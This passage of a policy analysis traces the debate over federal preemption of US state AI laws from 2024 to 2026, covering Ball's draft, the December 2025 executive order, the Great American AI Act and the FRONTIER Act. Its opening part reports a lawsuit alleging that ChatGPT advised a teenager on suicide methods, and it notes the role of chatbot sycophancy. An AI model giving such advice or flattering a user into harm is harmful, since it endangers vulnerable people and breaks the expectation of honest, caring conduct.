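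The last case is a negligence suit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, reports that they alleged ChatGPT had advised him on methods. The draft would let such a suit proceed. It would have courts consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control," meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. These factors could help a developer whose open-weight model a stranger had modified, but they would be less help to a company running its own chatbot. Neither factor creates a presumption for or against liability.

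The airbag problem from *Geier* is also small here, because Ball's draft does not give developers a federally protected choice of safety designs that a jury verdict could override.

It is less clear what a court could order. Raine's parents also sought an injunction under California's general unfair competition law that would require age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. The draft preserves general laws "provided such laws do not impose obligations on developers" concerning training or release, and OpenAI could argue that this condition rules out parts of the injunction. Another clause preserves general laws that "do not target AI developers," without that condition. If the second clause prevails, a California court could order safeguards that the draft would bar the state legislature from enacting.

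### From limiting liability to relying on it

In 2024 Ball wanted Congress to restrict the states' power to hold AI developers liable. By October 2025 he was using developers' liability under state law to justify restricting other state laws.

| | 2024 article | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Model-level regulation | Developer rules in four areas |
| Federal rules in return | None required | Safety frameworks and model specifications |
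| Liability | Presumption that the user is responsible | Common law continues to apply |
| Duration | No end date | Three years |

The change was gradual. While SB 1047 was still pending, Ball helped Brian Chau and Van Lindberg write a preemption bill that kept the presumption against users. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World, said that the common law would help determine the ideal rules "in the long run." In early 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball warned that tort liability, the part of the common law that compensates people for harm, could end the software industry's dynamism. But he thought developers could not avoid it, because judges could extend it to AI without a new statute. He considered giving companies legal protection if they followed recognized best practices, or letting AI systems negotiate contracts that divided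 the risk.

The Raine lawsuit changed his emphasis. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball called it "the tort system working as designed," mainly because courts deal with harms that have happened, while legislators have to guess at future ones. The case depended partly on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Ball pointed out that the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's law, SB 1047 and SB 53 do not mention sycophancy. He still feared that unchecked litigation could crush the industry, and he wanted legislation to guide judges. The two factors in his draft offer very modest guidance of this kind.

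Ball made a longer historical argument in a November 2025 essay for Big Think. When trains began killing livestock, courts in northern states departed from precedent and made landowners, rather than railroads, build fences. He concluded that judges can adapt the law to help a new technology as well as to restrain it. He also hoped that courts might one day find a doctor careless for *not* using a diagnostic tool that outperforms humans.

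Legal scholars had already challenged Ball's 2024 position. He and Rozenshtein had argued that nobody yet knew what reasonable safety standards for AI were, and that the first carmakers might have built no cars if the law had held them to such standards. Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that properly limited liability suits a field whose risks are unclear and that shielding companies before anyone has found reliable safeguards is risky. Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, similarly defends negligence as flexible enough for general-purpose models. Negligence also takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

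The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to governing AI by lawsuit because companies settle even weak claims to avoid bad publicity, the remaining cases take years, and small firms may not survive the expense. Ball concedes some of this in Big Think. He adds that tort law does little to prevent a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the company anyway, which is why his draft adds safety disclosure. He also admits that most tort law is state law and can differ from state to state. The draft would leave those differences in place while suspending some state AI laws.

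As worded, the 2025 draft would also probably not stop most of a new SB 1047. This gap is surprising because Ball's 2024 proposal targeted model-level rules of this kind. A state license for frontier models, or a mandatory standard to prevent catastrophes, does not concern pricing, discrimination or mental health, and it requires more than disclosure. A developer could cite the draft's opening section, in which Congress would declare prescriptive regulation of a young technology inappropriate, but no operative clause forbids such a license or standard.

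### Preemption without an agreed policy

Bullock thinks Congress should decide how to regulate a subject before preempting state laws on it. Ball's draft partly meets this test. It would replace state rules on frontier disclosure with federal ones, but it would also suspend state rules on algorithmic pricing and discrimination without setting AI-specific federal rules for either. The Cato Institute argues that existing law already covers much AI discrimination and fraud, which makes the gap smaller. But Bullock thinks Congress should leave an area to existing law only as a deliberate decision about a subject it understands.

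He still thought the draft struck "approximately the correct balance" and defined its targets better than any other public proposal. He found the mental health category much too broad and suspected that Ball had meant laws about AI therapy. He also said three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier, and suggested two.

When Ball published the draft, he credited Bullock in Hyperdimensional with the point that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules. He admitted that no such agreement existed for AI, which made it hard to say what Congress should preempt. But unlike Bullock, he concluded that if nobody knows the right rules, the states should not be writing them yet either. They disagree about which error would do more harm. Bullock would accept some bad state laws in order to learn from them, while Ball fears that the number of laws would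 slow the technology even if none of them conflicted. The three-year limit is a reasonable compromise between them, provided Congress learns something in that time.

The exemption for generally applicable laws is a more practical problem. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no court decisions that do much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI. SB 53 clearly would not qualify, because it singles out AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify, because it forbids copying a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover an older law that happens to burden AI more than other products. Bullock expects years of litigation, with different courts reaching different answers.

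Ball's draft reduces this problem by preempting state laws in only four areas. The ELVIS Act falls outside all four, so a court would not have to classify it. But a state could rewrite its civil rights law to require bias testing of "any software" sold for hiring, without mentioning AI. Vendors would argue the law targets them and regulates how they evaluate their models, and the state would argue it applies equally to a spreadsheet. Specialists have since disagreed about similar language in a 2026 House draft that would block state laws "specifically regulating" model development. Bullock considers the House draft's preemption "sweeping," while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* describes it as "extremely narrow."

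## The executive order and the bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

Three weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Ball helped draft. The plan proposed withholding AI-related federal money from states with "burdensome AI regulations." Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would examine whether those rules interfered with its work. The plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." It defined neither phrase, so a state could not tell which laws put its federal money at risk.

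### The order of December 2025

Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, went further. It gave several agencies a part in opposing state AI laws, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes:

- The Justice Department would form a task force to sue states whose AI laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or were otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and refer them to the task force.
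- Commerce would withhold broadband (BEAD) money from the states on the list, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- The FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain how its ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models, including where a state requires changes to "truthful outputs."

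The order also asked White House advisers to work with Congress on a law preempting state AI rules. That law was to leave in place state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. These exceptions do not clearly apply to the lawsuits, so the task force could still challenge a child safety statute.

Each of these tools has legal problems. Courts strike down state laws that unduly restrict interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. The FCC's chairman had suggested relying on a statute that stops states from blocking telecommunications services, but a duty to publish a safety plan does not obviously block those services.

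The funding conditions are legally doubtful too. Congress may attach conditions to federal money if they relate to the program's purpose and do not coerce the states. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld five percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it rejected one that put all of a state's Medicaid money at risk. A small state that depends heavily on its broadband money, such as Montana, would therefore have a much better coercion argument than New York. Congress wrote both of those conditions, whereas the administration would be adding its own to a program Congress already designed. Appeals courts split when the first Trump administration tried something similar with criminal justice grants to "sanctuary" cities.

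The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the order did not stop state frontier AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, California's SB 53 took effect in January, and Illinois enacted a stricter law later in 2026.

Colorado did back down from its 2024 AI Act, the order's example of an onerous law. In 2026 the legislature replaced the act with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly. The new law still covers automated systems that help make consequential decisions about people and still puts duties on their developers. The order may have added pressure, but Governor Polis had called lawmakers back to revise the act four months before Trump signed the order. A court fight over Colorado's AI legislation was still going on in late October 2026. The replacement makes the state a poorer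 test of the administration's theories, because a ruling on SB 189 would not settle whether the original act was lawful.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework for federal legislation that relied on the term "undue burden" to describe state laws' effects on AI. The term has no settled meaning in preemption law, though judges use it in other fields, such as interstate commerce cases, where they weigh a state law's burdens against its local benefits. A preemption clause with that wording would require them to do the same weighing for one AI law after another. Cruz and Blackburn's failed 2025 compromise had the same defect.

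### Congress tries again

House Republican leaders had already tried to revive the moratorium in late 2025 by adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The final bill left it out.

Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, released her own preemption draft in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, she presented it as a way to put Trump's December order into law and called for "one federal rulebook for AI." The draft would place a duty of care on developers and require safeguards for minors, so it offered much more in return for preemption than the moratorium had.

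In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump then signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime, built on powers that Congress had not designed for AI. These events gave Congress another reason to act, because a federal law, promoted in 2025 mainly as a way to protect developers from the states, might also protect them from improvised federal orders.

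Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties."

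Much of the safety regime in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* came from the states. The bill covered developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue that had trained a model using over 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, as they already do under California's SB 53. The deadlines for reporting safety incidents also matched California's.

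The main addition was a requirement that large developers hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the first audit would come within a year of enactment, then others every six months. Besides checking compliance, an auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

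Bullock doubted that Illinois could run its audits well, and he expected more from a federal agency that could license auditors and police their conflicts of interest. But he pointed out that a developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's recommendations without clearly breaking the law. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had reviewed, except where a victim could prove willful misconduct causing death or serious injury, so auditors would have little reason to fear liability for careless work. Victims could still sue the developer, because the preemption section preserved common law remedies.

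In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Both this bar and the audit requirement would last three years. Since the audits could start as late as a year after enactment, states might give up their powers for three years and get only about two years of audits in return.

State attorneys general could receive the audit reports and enforce the federal rules in court, much as states can enforce nutrition labeling rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

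### What counts as developing a model

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and "preempt" California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. The draft's text does not support this distinction, because the same clause would block both groups of laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* incorrectly reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws. The states would lose their own rules but keep a role in enforcing the federal ones.

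It is harder to tell how many other laws the clause would block. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever the legislature calls it. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on certain meat sales because it functioned "as a command to slaughterhouses," which federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, the clause might block a chatbot safety law if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly block Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was less sure about Idaho's chatbot law and similar laws.

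The reply in Out of Control accused Bullock of repeatedly leaving out the word "model." The draft defines a model as a set of numerical weights learned from data. A chatbot or hiring tool is a system built around a model, and the draft expressly lets states regulate systems and products once the model inside them has been deployed. The Texas law concerns systems, and the state's attorney general cannot seek penalties until a system has been deployed. Idaho's law applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public. These companies can comply by adding filters, crisis referrals or parental controls, without retraining the model. On this view, the clause would preempt the frontier laws, parts of AB 2013, some California privacy rules and little else.

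The reply is convincing about Texas and Idaho, but weaker where it treats model development as the business of a few companies. Only a few companies develop frontier models, but the clause covers "any" model. Under the draft's definitions, a small firm that trains a program to score job applicants has developed a model, and so has a firm that fine-tunes someone else's. Colorado's duties on such firms could therefore be at risk, even if its duties on employers are safe.

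The answers from Trahan's office also suggest that preemption would reach further. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark images, audio and video made by AI. Because this rule covers the output of a finished product, the reply's reading would seem to protect it from preemption. If part of SB 942 counts as regulating model development, parts of some chatbot laws might too. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have little precedent for interpreting it.

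Bullock concluded that the draft had the best federal safety rules yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed. He was most concerned about laws states might pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks became clearer.

### The FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on AI developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic frontier risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people use AI. The narrower bill removed most of the dispute between Bullock and his critic, because AB 2013 and the chatbot laws fall outside all three areas.

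The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This would apparently prevent the administration from using export controls for that purpose, as it did in June.

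| | Ball's draft (October 2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Model rules on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health | Any law specifically regulating AI model development | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Length of the bar | Three years | Three years | Official summary gives no end date |
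| Main threshold for safety duties | $1 billion in research spending over 36 months | $500 million in annual revenue | $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months and $50 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | None | Every six months | Yearly, with continuing assessment of the largest developers |

Like Ball's draft, the June draft would last three years and protect developers too small to have any obligations under it. But it would block a broader range of state laws, including rules on subjects such as copyright disclosure and a state license for frontier models, which Ball's draft overlooks. It would also require audits and incident reports from large developers, which Ball's draft does not.

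The FRONTIER Act's wording is closer to Ball's draft. Both restrict "new substantive obligations on AI developers," and both use a figure of a billion dollars in spending over 36 months, including spending by affiliates. The official summary does not mention Ball, and the similarity alone does not show that the sponsors copied him. The bill shares two weaknesses with his draft. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws are covered, although the summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. A state could also still require a license for frontier models, because a license is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports.

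Ball's proposal and the FRONTIER Act differ most on children. Ball would suspend state mental health rules for model developers and require some companies to publish model specifications. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement and leaves the protection of minors to the states.

Samuel Hammond, the Foundation for American Innovation's director of AI policy, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. He praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier" through "a coherent federal standard," and he expected independent auditors to adapt faster than fixed rules could. The release gives his FAI title, but under the Open Voice Policy the endorsement is his own. Hammond also liked that the bill would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone." It would do so only at the federal level, because its preemption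 is so narrow that states could still regulate the smaller companies he wanted to spare. Ball had started at OpenAI a few weeks earlier, so any position he now takes on the bill concerns his employer's obligations.

Bullock, who had opposed the June draft as written, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though he thought passing it would be hard. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That condition is sensible because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the basic rules for frameworks and auditors, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

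Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" for developers in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, supported the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork." The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

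### The Senate talks and the midterm elections

In September, Cruz was negotiating stronger federal powers with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to a Reuters report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but outsiders could not tell how many because the senators had not published the text. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The draft was a large shift for Cruz, whose 2025 moratorium included no federal safety rules.

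In 2025 Republicans could try to pass preemption through reconciliation without Democratic votes. After the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections, Republicans will need Democratic support in the new Congress, and Trump can still veto anything he considers too strict. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

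Many Democrats want more than the sponsors have offered. Bullock quotes the House Democrats' AI commission, which had dismissed the June draft as failing to "meet the enormity of the moment." Making the federal rules a floor might win over some Democrats, because states could then keep their frontier laws and add stricter ones. It would also answer Haworth's objection and Bullock's worry about future state laws. But it would give up the single national standard that the sponsors promised in July, and Republicans who joined the effort to end the patchwork of state laws would have much less reason to vote for the bill.
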